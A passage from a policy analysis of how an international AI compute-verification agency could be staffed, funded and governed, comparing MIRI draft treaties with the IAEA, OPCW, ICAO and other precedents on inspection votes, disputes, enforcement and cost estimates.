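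An AI agency could divide the work in the same way. Engineers on loan from rival governments could agree on the utilisation that a competent operator should reach with a given type of chip and model. The agency's employees would then decide whether the state in the example had a good explanation for reaching only 35%. Letting the borrowed engineers inspect the site would be riskier. UNSCOM, the UN commission that searched for Iraqi weapons in the 1990s, borrowed many of its inspectors from governments, which kept paying them. In 1999 the press reported that American intelligence had used the inspections to spy on Iraq. The Security Council replaced UNSCOM that year with a body whose inspectors were UN employees.

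Under the November agreement, American and Chinese inspectors would work together, and each government could send people it had already cleared to handle secrets. But nobody is likely to hold both an American and a Chinese clearance, so each country would still have to let in inspectors vetted only by its rival.

Outside specialists are the quickest to find. Two of them discovered serious gaps in OpenAI's monitoring in three weeks, but they needed the company's invitation. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that the three companies plan a body to certify outside auditors. If developers could choose among certified auditors, a strict auditor might lose customers. An international agency could avoid this by assigning and paying the auditors itself.

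### Paying people who could work for an AI company

According to Andersson Sundén and colleagues, inspectors at the IAEA and OPCW earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers working on frontier AI may earn $500,000 to $3 million. Salaries for a hundred inspectors would therefore total $8 million to $13 million a year at the existing agencies' rates, or $50 million to $300 million at AI companies' rates.

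The November agreement would need many of these people, because two inspectors must approve every run above 1e22 FLOP. MIRI estimates that the compute for a run of that size costs about $10,000. If the approval took both inspectors a week, their pay, excluding travel, would total $3,000 to $5,000 at the existing agencies' rates. At the companies' rates it would total at least $19,000, so the inspection could easily cost more than the training.

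Some good engineers will accept lower pay for public work. The UK's AI Security Institute, for example, hired its chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, from Google DeepMind. The pay gap would also shrink under a ban like the one in MIRI's drafts, which would put many frontier researchers out of work. The International Science and Technology Center set a precedent by paying former Soviet weapons scientists to do civilian research. Under a system of model audits, AI companies would keep hiring, and the agency would have to compete with them.

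Inspectors who used to work for AI companies might own shares in a company they inspect, or hope to go back to it. The agency could require them to sell the shares and bar them from working for inspected companies for a year or two after they leave the agency. Both rules would make the job less attractive, so the agency would probably have to pay more.

The OPCW limits its inspectors to seven years of service, which Andersson Sundén and colleagues say causes a brain drain that an AI agency should learn from. But they say AI capabilities change in cycles of 6 to 24 months, so an engineer who left a company seven years ago would have missed at least three cycles. Regular turnover would bring in people with recent experience, though many of those leaving would go to work for the companies they had inspected. Paid retraining, perhaps at a joint laboratory, would let an agency keep its staff longer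 without their knowledge going out of date.

### What existing agencies spend

The IAEA's *The Agency's Programme and Budget 2026–2027* (2025) sets a regular budget of €442.1 million for 2026, of which €171.4 million is for nuclear verification. Salaries and benefits make up 74% of operating spending across the agency. Long-serving staff also cost money after they leave. At the end of 2023, the IAEA owed €409 million in future health insurance for former officials and had set nothing aside for it.

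The OPCW is much smaller, with around 500 staff, including about 100 inspectors, and a budget of about €80 million a year. CERN, which runs its own large machines, spends more than a billion Swiss francs a year and has well over 2,000 staff. An AI agency that only inspected others would have costs similar to those of the first two, unless it also needed a lot of computing power.

Neither MIRI draft gives a budget or staff numbers in its article on the agency, but the IAEA's workload allows a rough estimate of how many inspectors it would need. The IAEA has about 1,300 sites under safeguards, or roughly five for each regular inspector. MIRI's drafts would cover every cluster above 16 H100-equivalents, which cost around $500,000 in 2025. If there were 5,000 such clusters, an agency with the IAEA's ratio would need over 1,000 inspectors.

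Both drafts try to keep this number down. States may not spread their chips over more sites than can feasibly be monitored, and the technical staff can require them to move chips into fewer buildings. A university with 24 chips in a basement, for example, might have to move them to a commercial data centre and use them remotely. Inspectors should be able to get from an international airport to any site within about 12 hours.

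### The price of running part of the work again

Suppose the agency wants to repeat 1% of a run of 1e24 FLOP, which is 1e22 FLOP. At 40% utilisation, an H100 performs 3.96e14 operations per second:

1e22 ÷ 3.96e14 ≈ 25 million seconds ≈ 7,000 H100-hours

Rental prices vary with the provider, the length of the contract and demand. At $3 an hour, a mid-range price for an H100, the check costs about $21,000. That is roughly twice what MIRI's estimate implies, partly because MIRI used prices for newer chips, which do more computation per dollar.

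| Work to repeat | H100-hours | Cost at $3 an hour | H100s needed to finish in 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% of a 1e24 run | 7,000 | $21,000 | 10 |
| The whole disputed run, at 35% utilisation | 737,000 | $2.2 million | 1,024 |
| 1% of a 1e27 run | 7 million | $21 million | 9,700 |
| A whole 1e27 run | 700 million | $2.1 billion | 970,000 |

Checking 1% of a single 1e27 run would cost about a tenth of the IAEA's annual regular budget for verification. The figures also assume that the agency's chips run as fast as the developer's. If software that makes results reproducible slowed the agency's chips by 67%, as Arun and colleagues' library did on one type of chip, the two 1% checks would cost about $35,000 and $35 million.

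A 1% sample may not be enough to detect a false record. If a tenth of the 1,000 segments in a run's record are false, a random sample of 10 has a 65% chance of including at least one of them. Raising that chance to 95% would require checking 29 segments, which at $3 an hour would cost about $61,000 for the smaller run and $61 million for the larger one. An agency with a fixed budget would have to check fewer runs in order to check each one more thoroughly.

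### Does the agency need its own computing centre?

Under a cap of 1e24 FLOP, the agency could easily afford its own chips. A thousand checks a year, each repeating 1% of a training run at the cap, would take 7 million H100-hours, or 800 chips running all year. At the 2025 price given by Scher and colleagues, about $31,000 per chip, buying them would cost $25 million, little more than renting them for a year. With 1,024 chips, which would cost $32 million, the agency could also repeat an entire disputed run in a month.

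The case for buying is weaker if runs of 1e27 FLOP are legal. The 9,700 chips needed for a one-month check would cost about $300 million, not counting the building, electricity and staff. Renting them for the month would cost $21 million, so the agency would have to make about 15 such checks before buying became cheaper. At only three checks a year, that would take five years, and the chips would be out of date by then.

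Google, Microsoft and Amazon rent out large numbers of chips, but they also develop frontier models or invest in companies that do. A developer would not want to run its training code in a competitor's data centre, and a rival government might not trust the result. The September draft avoids these problems by having the ISIA repeat declared work at its own facility. But an exact repeat may require the same type of chip, so the agency would need either several types of chip or software that gives identical results on different types.

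For the largest runs, the agency could use the developer's own chips. Repeating 1% of a 100-day run would occupy the developer's cluster for one day. Inspectors would have to verify that the chips were redoing the work rather than returning stored answers, which they could do by checking a few steps on a smaller set of trusted machines. This suggests that the agency needs a centre of about a thousand chips for disputes and small runs, and a treaty right to use developers' machines for large ones.

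### Who could withhold the money

The September draft would assess states' contributions on a scale derived from the UN's, with a floor and a ceiling that the Executive Council sets. States have a duty to pay assessed contributions, but they may still pay late. The United States and China are together responsible for 45% of the IAEA's budget, and both have increasingly failed to pay on time, according to a Korea Times column by John Carlson and John Tilemann, who was chief of staff to two of the agency's directors-general.

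In May 2026, €124.2 million of the IAEA's 2025 contributions was still outstanding, according to the EU. The following month, the Director General said that the IAEA could cover its operations only until mid-August. The EU's *Board of Governors International Atomic Energy Agency* (2026) recorded that more than half of the members had not yet paid their 2026 contributions. The main penalty, loss of voting rights, applies only to members more than two years in arrears, so a large contributor can cause a crisis long before it loses its vote.

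The UN has the same problem. Its members owed it $1.586 billion by December 2025, and its 2026 budget abolished 2,900 posts, according to IISD, a research institute that reports on UN meetings.

A low cap on each state's share would reduce this leverage. If the United States and China each paid 10% of an AI agency's budget, their combined share would fall from 45% to 20%. Everyone else would have to cover 80% instead of 55%, so their contributions would rise by almost half.

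Large contributors can also pressure an agency by refusing to let its budget grow. Members agreed to keep the IAEA's budget for 2026 and 2027 at the 2025 level in cash terms, which cut €51 million from the original proposal. In May 2026 the G-77 (2026), a group of developing countries, pointed out that the second year without an inflation adjustment meant a further 3.8% cut. A frozen budget would hurt an AI agency more, because the cost of checking 1% of a run rises in proportion to its size.

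Under the November agreement, by contrast, only the members of the Executive Council pay, on a scale they set themselves. At first those members are the United States and China. Either could cut off much of the CTB's money by withholding its share. Either could also block the budget without breaking its obligations, because the council adopts it by consensus. Without the CTB's work, the two governments would still have their own inspectors and intelligence services. The countries that depend on the CTB would suffer most, and they would have no vote on its budget.

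CERN sets each member's contribution according to its average net national income over three years, and its council can limit any member's share. This spreads the cost reasonably well among European countries, where the largest contributor, Germany, pays about a fifth. In a worldwide laboratory, the same method would make the United States and China pay around 40% between them, because that is roughly their share of the world economy.

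Voluntary contributions give donors the most control, since they can stop giving without breaking a rule. The IAEA relies on them for part of its core work. In 2026 it needed €40.2 million for verification that its regular budget did not cover, nearly a fifth of the operating total. Carlson and Tilemann warn that such funding can give donors disproportionate influence over the agency's priorities. The September draft lists safety research, training and similar activities as the purposes of voluntary contributions and leaves inspections to the regular budget, which reduces this risk only if that budget is large enough.

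### Money from the companies

The American standards body that Hassabis proposes would depend mostly on money from AI companies, although independent experts would dominate its board, according to The Next Web's *Demis Hassabis wants a Wall Street-style referee for AI*. The article raises the question of whether such a body could ever tell the companies to stop.

In September 2026 OpenAI confirmed that it was working on a standards body with Anthropic and Google (The Straits Times, *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body*, 2026). Stan, citing The Information, reports that the body would have no government oversight, although the companies had originally wanted some. The plan for oversight stalled when a draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the Trump administration. If the three companies shared the cost equally and could leave at any time,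 one departure would remove a third of the body's funding. A company facing an unfavourable finding could threaten to leave without saying why.

A compulsory fee would remove that threat. Governments could collect it from developers in proportion to the training compute they declared and pass it on to the agency. A 1% check costs, by definition, about 1% of the compute bill for the original run, so a 2% fee would cover the check and leave some money for staff. The agency's income would grow with the runs it had to inspect.

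The fee would give developers another reason to understate their compute, though a 2% saving is small compared with the penalties for a false declaration. The agency would also earn more when companies trained more, and lose income whenever it refused or paused a run. Assessed contributions could pay the inspectors' salaries, so that only the budget for computing time depended on fees.

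## Who would have the last word, and what would protect a technical finding from member states?

An agency with good engineers and a secure budget could still lose control of a finding once governments voted on it. Most proposals describe measurement in far more detail than that vote. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares the enforcement measures in eight proposals but leaves for later research the questions of who would run the controls and how the signatories would settle disputes. The two MIRI drafts contain voting rules, and older treaties on chemical weapons, nuclear material and civil aviation have rules that an AI treaty could copy.

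### How many states can block an inspection

Inspections are hardest for governments to block under the Chemical Weapons Convention. Under Article IX, paragraph 17, a challenge inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the 41-member council, or 31 members, vote against it within 12 hours. They may do so only if they consider the request frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the convention. The accuser and the accused may not take part in the decision, so if both sit on the council, any nine of the other 39 members can ensure the inspection goes ahead by not voting against it.

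The September draft reverses the default by requiring a majority of the 15-member council, or eight votes, to approve an inspection. Five seats belong to the permanent members of the UN Security Council (Britain, China, France, Russia and the United States), but they have no veto and the other ten members can outvote them. However, the quorum is two-thirds, or ten members, so any six could prevent a vote by staying away. The five permanent members would need only one ally to do this. The draft also does not stop the accused state from voting on its own case.

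Under the November agreement, the United States and China must both approve an inspection. They may admit other states to the council, but decisions would still require consensus, so each new member would also have a veto. If each member of a five-member council had an independent 90% chance of approving a justified inspection, all five would approve it only 59% of the time.

| Council | Decision | Votes needed | Smallest group that can block it |
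|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical weapons, 41 members | Stop a challenge inspection | 31 | 11, or 9 if both disputing states are members |
| Chemical weapons, 41 members | Decide that a state broke the convention | 28 | 14 |
| Test ban, 51 members | Approve an on-site inspection | 30 | 22 |
| IAEA Board, 35 members | Decide that a state broke its safeguards agreement | 18 if all vote | 18 if all vote, or 12 who stay away |
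| September draft, 15 members | Approve a challenge inspection | 8 | 8, or 6 who stay away |
| September draft, 15 members | Appoint or dismiss the Director-General | 10 if all attend | 6 |
| November agreement, 2 members | Any of these | 2 | 1 |
| UN Security Council, 15 members | Impose binding sanctions | 9, with no permanent member against | 1 permanent member, or any 7 members |

Whether an inspection goes ahead when governments do nothing matters more than the size of the council. If eight members of the September council depended on the accused state for trade and chose to abstain, the request for an inspection would fail. Under the chemical weapons rule, the same council would need 12 votes to stop the inspection, so the eight abstentions would let it proceed. The disadvantage of that rule is that a state could use inspections to harass a rival or look for secrets, although the September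 draft limits this by allowing at most 20 inspections a year in any one country.

Even a generous rule for challenge inspections has no effect if no state requests one, and no state ever has under the Chemical Weapons Convention. Andersson Sundén and colleagues argue that governments avoid such requests when a great power backs the suspected violator. They propose automatic triggers, so that an anomaly in compute monitoring would send inspectors to a site without any state having to make an accusation. The IAEA's special inspections are a partial precedent. According to *The Open-Weight Paradox*, the agency may start one when it considers its information insufficient. A state can still refuse, as North Korea did in 1993.

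The trigger would need careful calibration. Suppose inspectors assumed 50% utilisation and visited any site where the declared work left more than 20% of the chip-hours unexplained. They would visit every site that ran below 40%, including the one in the example, even if its declaration was exact. Governments would therefore have to accept some visits to honest operators, and might do so more readily if they voted on the trigger before anyone knew which sites it would select.

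### Can a council act as a court?

In civil aviation, Article 84 of the Chicago Convention, which founded ICAO, lets a state ask the ICAO Council to decide a dispute about the convention if negotiation fails, even if the other side does not consent. Council members may not vote on disputes they are party to. The loser can appeal to the International Court of Justice (ICJ), the UN's court for disputes between states, or to an arbitral tribunal that both sides accept, and the ruling on appeal is final. If an airline defies a final decision, other members must keep it out of their airspace. A state that does not comply loses its votes in ICAO.

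The council had this power for about 80 years before it first ruled on the merits of a dispute. Australia and the Netherlands brought that case against Russia in 2022, over the shooting down of Flight MH17 in 2014. The council found in May 2025 that Russia had broken the convention, and Russia appealed to the ICJ that September.

At the declared speed, the site in the example could complete 33 more runs of 1e24 FLOP during a three-year wait for a ruling. The Chicago Convention also suspends most council decisions during an appeal. An AI treaty might instead have to keep the chips off, or at least let judges issue an interim order within days. The operator would then deserve compensation if it won. At $3 per chip-hour, three years of lost time on 1,024 H100s would cost about $81 million.

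The MIRI drafts let the council judge disputes but omit the aviation treaty's right of appeal to a court and its ban on voting by parties to the dispute. Their dispute article covers complaints against other states but not against the agency. A state that had to switch off its chips because the technical staff could not obtain "sufficient assurance" would have no formal way to challenge that assessment before an independent judge.

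The council also has some influence over the rules it applies. Under Article XIV of the September draft, the Secretariat can change definitions if a majority of the council agrees. During the dispute, the Secretariat and council could redefine training compute to include abandoned attempts, which would move the declared run from just under the cap to just over it. A simple protection would be to judge every run by the definitions in force when it started. Changing the voting rules would be much harder, because a single member can reject an amendment. If the six-member boycott turned out to be a serious problem, one of the states that used it could veto an amendment to fix it.

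Six council members could also use the quorum rule to reverse an emergency reduction of the compute cap by the Director-General. The reduction lapses after 30 days unless the council approves it, and those six could prevent a quorum by staying away.

### Courts, tribunals and arbitrators

The IAEA and chemical weapons treaties refer some disputes to outside judges, but neither lets those judges decide the main question, whether a state has cheated. The IAEA Statute sends unresolved disputes about its meaning to the ICJ, unless the parties choose another method. Under the IAEA's standard safeguards agreement, a dispute between the agency and a state can go to three arbitrators. Each side picks one, and those two choose the third. But arbitrators cannot overturn a finding by the agency's Board that the agency cannot verify that no nuclear material has gone missing, though the state can argue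 its case before the Board.

Article XIV of the Chemical Weapons Convention lets members take a dispute to the ICJ only by mutual consent. The council may also offer its help, recommend a deadline or call on the parties to start negotiations. Scher and colleagues cite this article as a model for their own dispute procedure, but the procedure does not mention a court.

Consent is a general problem with the ICJ. Peace Magazine's *Project Save the World's “AI Risk Inquiry” Final Recommendations* suggests that the court could authorise the monitoring and enforcement of new AI laws. But the court has no inspectors and can decide a case only if the states involved have accepted its jurisdiction. Of the five permanent members of the Security Council, only Britain accepts that jurisdiction in general. An AI treaty would need a clause binding its members to accept the court's rulings, and the United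 States and China might refuse to sign the treaty or exempt themselves from the clause.

A specialised tribunal could include judges who understand AI training. *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges*, a 2024 proposal from the Canadian think tank CIGI, suggests a separate adjudication mechanism alongside a council for political decisions, a commission for scientific advice and an agency to monitor implementation. The governments that make the rules would then not also judge the cases, but they would still have to appoint the judges. The United States blocked new appointments to the World Trade Organization's appeals body until, in December 2019, too few members remained to hear a case. It disabled the body without leaving the organisation or openly defying a ruling. An AI tribunal would be safer from this tactic if judges stayed in office until their successors arrived.

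A tribunal would have more to do under a licensing system. *A Narrow Path*, a 2024 plan by the campaign group ControlAI, begins with national measures meant to prevent superintelligence for 20 years, then calls for international institutions that could survive geopolitical rivalry. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, the plan would ban training runs above 1e27 FLOP and require a licence for those above 1e25. They also list on-site inspectors, approval before training and kill switches among its measures, but not challenge inspections.

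Under those thresholds, the run in the example would not need a licence, since the site would take almost 11 months to reach 1e25 FLOP at its declared speed. But the site would need one, because the plan also requires a licence for hardware above 1e17 operations per second, and 1,024 H100s can perform 1e18. The dispute would then probably be about whether the authority should revoke the site's licence. Courts are familiar with that kind of case, and judges could require the authority to give its reasons, show the operator the evidence and follow its own rules.

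Judges would also be well suited to interpreting a treaty, such as deciding whether training compute includes an abandoned attempt, but less suited to deciding whether the chips reached 35% or 40% utilisation. The 1960 Indus Waters Treaty between India and Pakistan similarly sends technical differences to a neutral engineer and legal disputes to a court of arbitration. In 2016 the two countries disagreed about which procedure applied to two Indian hydroelectric projects. The World Bank paused both procedures that December and let both go ahead in 2022, but India refused to take part in the arbitration. An AI treaty could avoid some of that trouble by naming one official to decide, without appeal, where each question goes.

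### The Security Council and its veto

Other bodies or states would have to enforce a council ruling or a court judgment. Wasil observes that the IAEA and the OPCW rely largely on the Security Council and individual states for enforcement. *Dial E for Ethical Enforcement* (2026) warns that states with a veto can protect themselves or their allies from referral and sanctions. The UN Charter requires a party to a dispute to abstain when the Security Council recommends a peaceful settlement, but not when it imposes sanctions.

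Under the September draft, no state can veto a finding, but the strongest response, binding sanctions, can still be vetoed in the UN Security Council. The draft's own council can require a violator to accept more monitoring or give up hardware, but it can only call for sanctions. If China lost a vote in that council by 14 to 1, it could still veto binding sanctions in the Security Council.

The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran included an unusual way around the Security Council veto. If a participating state complained of serious non-performance, the old UN sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Council voted to keep them lifted. A veto could therefore block continued relief but not the formal return of sanctions. Britain, France and Germany used the procedure in August 2025 and considered the sanctions restored a month later. Iran, Russia and China rejected this as legally invalid, and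 the procedure could not make Russia and China apply the sanctions.

An AI treaty could apply the same default to something its members control more directly, such as chip exports. Exporting states could agree to stop deliveries automatically after a finding of violation and resume them only if the agency's council voted to do so. This would work best if the exporters had written the rule into their own laws beforehand. It would do little against a state that made its own chips.

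The veto can also end an investigation. In November 2017 Russia blocked the renewal of a joint UN and OPCW team soon after it found Syria responsible for a sarin attack. The following June, members of the Chemical Weapons Convention voted 82 to 24 to have the OPCW's own staff identify those responsible for chemical attacks in Syria. An AI agency's inspectors would be better protected if the founding treaty gave them a permanent mandate, so that no state could remove them by refusing to renew it.

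### When each state decides for itself

Both MIRI drafts leave the last word on the use of force to individual states. A state with credible evidence of an attempt to build superintelligence may take a Protective Action before the council has ruled. The other members promise not to retaliate against a measured action or treat it as a provocation. As soon as security permits, the acting state must publish its aims and the conditions under which it will stop. The council reviews the action afterwards and can punish misuse as it would any other violation.

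That review would offer little protection against the largest powers. Under the November agreement, the United States and China could each veto a finding that its own strike was unnecessary. In the September council, either could lose the vote, but the strike would already have done its damage. Scher and colleagues accept that no agreement can stop a state from doing what it considers necessary for its own security.

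A state that loses a ruling can also withdraw from the agreement. *Dial E for Ethical Enforcement* cites North Korea's withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003 as evidence that voluntary arrangements are fragile. The MIRI drafts discourage withdrawal by requiring the departing state to give up or disable its large chip clusters first. Enforcing that condition would again raise the question of who may act against a state that refuses.

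### The director-general's job security

Governments that dislike a finding can pressure the official in charge. In April 2002, members of the Chemical Weapons Convention dismissed the OPCW's first Director-General, José Bustani, less than a year into his second term, after the United States campaigned for his removal. The vote was 48 to 7, with 43 abstentions. In 2003 the International Labour Organization's tribunal, which hears employment cases from many international bodies, ruled the dismissal unlawful and awarded him compensation, but another Director-General had already taken over.

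Under the September draft, the Director-General serves a four-year term, renewable once. Dismissal requires two-thirds of the council, so any six members can block it, which is reasonable protection. But the draft does not specify grounds for dismissal, so ten governments could remove a Director-General for publishing an accurate figure. It would be safer to limit the grounds to misconduct or incapacity and let a tribunal hear the case before the dismissal took effect.

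Reappointment creates a less visible kind of pressure. A second term also takes ten votes, so six members can refuse it. A Director-General who had to report against China in the third year of a first term would know that China needed only five allies to block a second. A single, longer term of perhaps seven years would remove this pressure.

Under the November agreement, recalling the Director-General requires consensus, so neither the United States nor China can do it alone. But either can veto a successor, and the agreement does not specify who runs the technical body while the post is empty. The agreement could let a deputy take over with full powers, so that neither government would gain anything by leaving the post empty.

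### Can the staff refuse instructions?

The IAEA Statute forbids the agency's staff to seek or accept instructions from any outside source, and member states promise not to influence them. Neither MIRI draft has such a rule in its article on the institution. In the November agreement the omission is partly deliberate, because many of the inspectors represent governments. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) similarly describes a possible verification authority as a technical body staffed by representatives of certain signatories. Representatives can usually explain a finding to their own government better than an international employee could, but they have a harder time reporting something that government does not want to hear.

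Inspectors also need legal protection from the state they inspect. In 2019, Iran temporarily prevented an IAEA inspector from leaving the country. The Chemical Weapons Convention gives its inspectors much the same personal protection as diplomats, and also protects their papers and samples. The organisation's Director-General can waive their immunity when it would obstruct justice. The September draft protects whistleblowers from prosecution but has no article on immunity for inspectors, who would read valuable code in foreign data centres and might be accused of spying.

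States could still influence an inspection by rejecting inspectors. Under both MIRI drafts, the inspected state must approve the inspectors. The chemical weapons rules let a state reject people from the standing list, but once it has received notice of an inspection, it cannot remove anyone from the team. An AI treaty could adopt the same cut-off to stop an accused state from rejecting the engineers who understand its training software.

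### Publishing the finding and the disagreements

The September draft keeps information about a declared run confidential unless the agency finds a violation, so a state that the inspectors cleared would have no published finding to show its accuser. The draft lets the Director-General release detailed results of model tests if this may be necessary to reduce the risk of human extinction, but that would hardly cover an ordinary dispute over 1.3e23 operations. The agency could instead publish a short statement after every inspection, giving the estimated range, the methods and any access the state refused, without revealing code or data.

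The inspectors' statement could also leave out any verdict on whether the state had complied. If they confirmed the declared model and data, they could report only the totals, 9.2e23 model FLOP and 1.23e24 hardware FLOP. Governments would then have less reason to accuse the inspectors of making a political judgement. But a council that received both numbers could choose the one that suited it, so separating measurement from judgement works well only if the treaty already specifies which number counts.

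Neither MIRI draft explicitly lets the council edit a technical finding, but neither forbids it. A treaty could state that the council may decide what follows from a finding but may not alter the finding itself. Members who thought a finding was wrong could ask a second team to repeat the work and publish both results.

Disagreement among inspectors is harder to handle. The chemical weapons rules allow inspectors to attach differing observations to a report. In 2019, after the OPCW found reasonable grounds to believe that attackers had used chlorine in the Syrian town of Douma, leaked documents showed that two inspectors disagreed with parts of the analysis. Russia and others used the leaks to attack the whole report. A signed dissent, published with the majority's reply, would probably have done less damage. But allowing such dissents might also encourage governments to place sympathetic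 people on the team, which is another reason to restrict their choice of inspectors.

### Evidence from more than one source

Governments have more trouble suppressing a finding that several groups can reach separately. The IAEA has long depended on outside help. According to *Dial E for Ethical Enforcement*, it detected Iraq's secret programme in 1991 and Iran's nuclear work partly through intelligence agencies and whistleblowers. Both MIRI drafts invite states to share intelligence with the technical staff and forbid them to interfere with one another's satellites and other remote sensors. All ten non-interference clauses in Andersson Sundén and colleagues' dataset come from bilateral treaties, although Scher and colleagues point to similar language in the multilateral test-ban treaty.

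How much this helps depends on the size of the site. Koopmanschap and Barten report that satellites can reliably detect data centres of about 10,000 H100-equivalents, partly because their cooling towers look out of place on such small buildings. In one test, a program that classified satellite images found every facility above 10 megawatts and missed all four below that level. The site in the example would draw roughly one megawatt. Its cooling equipment would look like a hospital's or hotel's from above, and its steady electricity demand would resemble a cold-storage warehouse's.

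The first evidence of an undeclared site would probably come from a spy, an employee or a record of chip sales. That evidence would be hard to publish without endangering someone or revealing how a government obtained it. The agency could use the tip to choose where to inspect, then base its finding only on what its own team measured. Other states could examine those measurements even if they distrusted the country that supplied the tip.

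Extra measurements can also narrow the range of an estimate. A single measurement of 1.05e24 FLOP with a typical error of 6% is only 0.8 typical errors above the cap. If five independent measurements, each with the same 6% error, average 1.05e24 FLOP, the typical error of the average falls to 2.7% and the result is 1.8 typical errors above the cap. That is much stronger evidence, though a careful tribunal might still hesitate. If all five teams relied on the same wrong figure for chip speed, the extra measurements would not correct it. The agency should therefore make sure that its sources differ in their assumptions as well as their nationality.

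### Would rivals trust anyone else's inspectors?

Scher and colleagues expect the United States and China to insist on verification based on their own analysis, so the proposed agreement gives both governments all the evidence. They see no need to give the technical body its own intelligence service, because states already have strong reasons to watch one another. Their case for separate verification is strong, because a government that might lose its lead in AI by stopping would hardly rely on a report from officials it did not choose.

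Arms control treaties between two states have tended to include stronger inspection rights than treaties with many members, which have relied more on consultation. The IAEA's Additional Protocol gives inspectors wider access, but it is voluntary, and *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* points out that the states of most concern can decline it. Reporting duties have also grown faster than the right to contest a finding. A global AI agency could therefore give Kenya or Brazil a vote and many duties while leaving the key evidence with the governments that own most of the chips.

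But two countries that verify separately can reach incompatible conclusions. If American analysts estimate 1.05e24 FLOP and Chinese analysts estimate 9.2e23, neither government has to accept the other's figure, and third countries cannot tell which is right. A neutral secretariat could give them a third figure. Andersson Sundén and colleagues also doubt that hundreds of separate bilateral inspections would be manageable.

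States can combine mutual inspection with inspection by a neutral body. Argentina and Brazil created a joint agency in 1991 to inspect each other's nuclear facilities, and the IAEA inspects them as well. This involves each country's own people and also gives outsiders a third party's finding. For AI, American and Chinese teams could verify each other's large sites while a neutral secretariat used the same measurements to publish its own estimate. The secretariat could inspect smaller countries directly. *The Open-Weight Paradox* describes a 2025 proposal by Robinson that follows a similar order, in which immediate talks between the United States and China would lead to an initial UN-convened agency by 2028.

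Wasil also objects that powerful states can withdraw their support from an agreement even when verification works, as the United States did when it left the Iran deal in 2018. Wasil notes, too, that the OPCW conducted no official investigation after the United States determined in 2024 that Russian forces had used chemical weapons in Ukraine. But Wasil does not conclude that such agencies are useless. An AI agreement might need to hold only for the 10, 30 or 50 years that researchers take to make advanced AI safe, and leaders could plan for periods of tension during that time.

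Brundage, in *Iran and the opportunities and limits of an “IAEA for AI”*, supports an agency but argues that credible facts are not enough to prevent a crisis. Few people doubted the IAEA's main conclusions about Iran, yet the dispute still led to bombing. The Board formally found Iran in breach in June 2025, years after the underlying violations, and Israel attacked the next day. Brundage also describes a "last mile" of facts that inspectors struggle to establish. Measuring enriched uranium was much easier than determining whether Iran had decided to build a weapon, a question on which the American and Israeli governments disagreed.

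Brundage expects tracking the ten largest data centres to be feasible, but tracking the top hundred or thousand to be much harder. Inspectors might also fail to notice if a company switched off an important safety feature to speed up automated AI research. The Iran nuclear deal aimed to keep the country about a year away from a bomb, which left time to negotiate. Brundage thinks the comparable interval for AI might be hours or even minutes for some changes, though it could also be months. Trusted AI auditors might eventually help inspectors keep up, but a council that seeks consensus for 24 hours before it votes could still be too slow.
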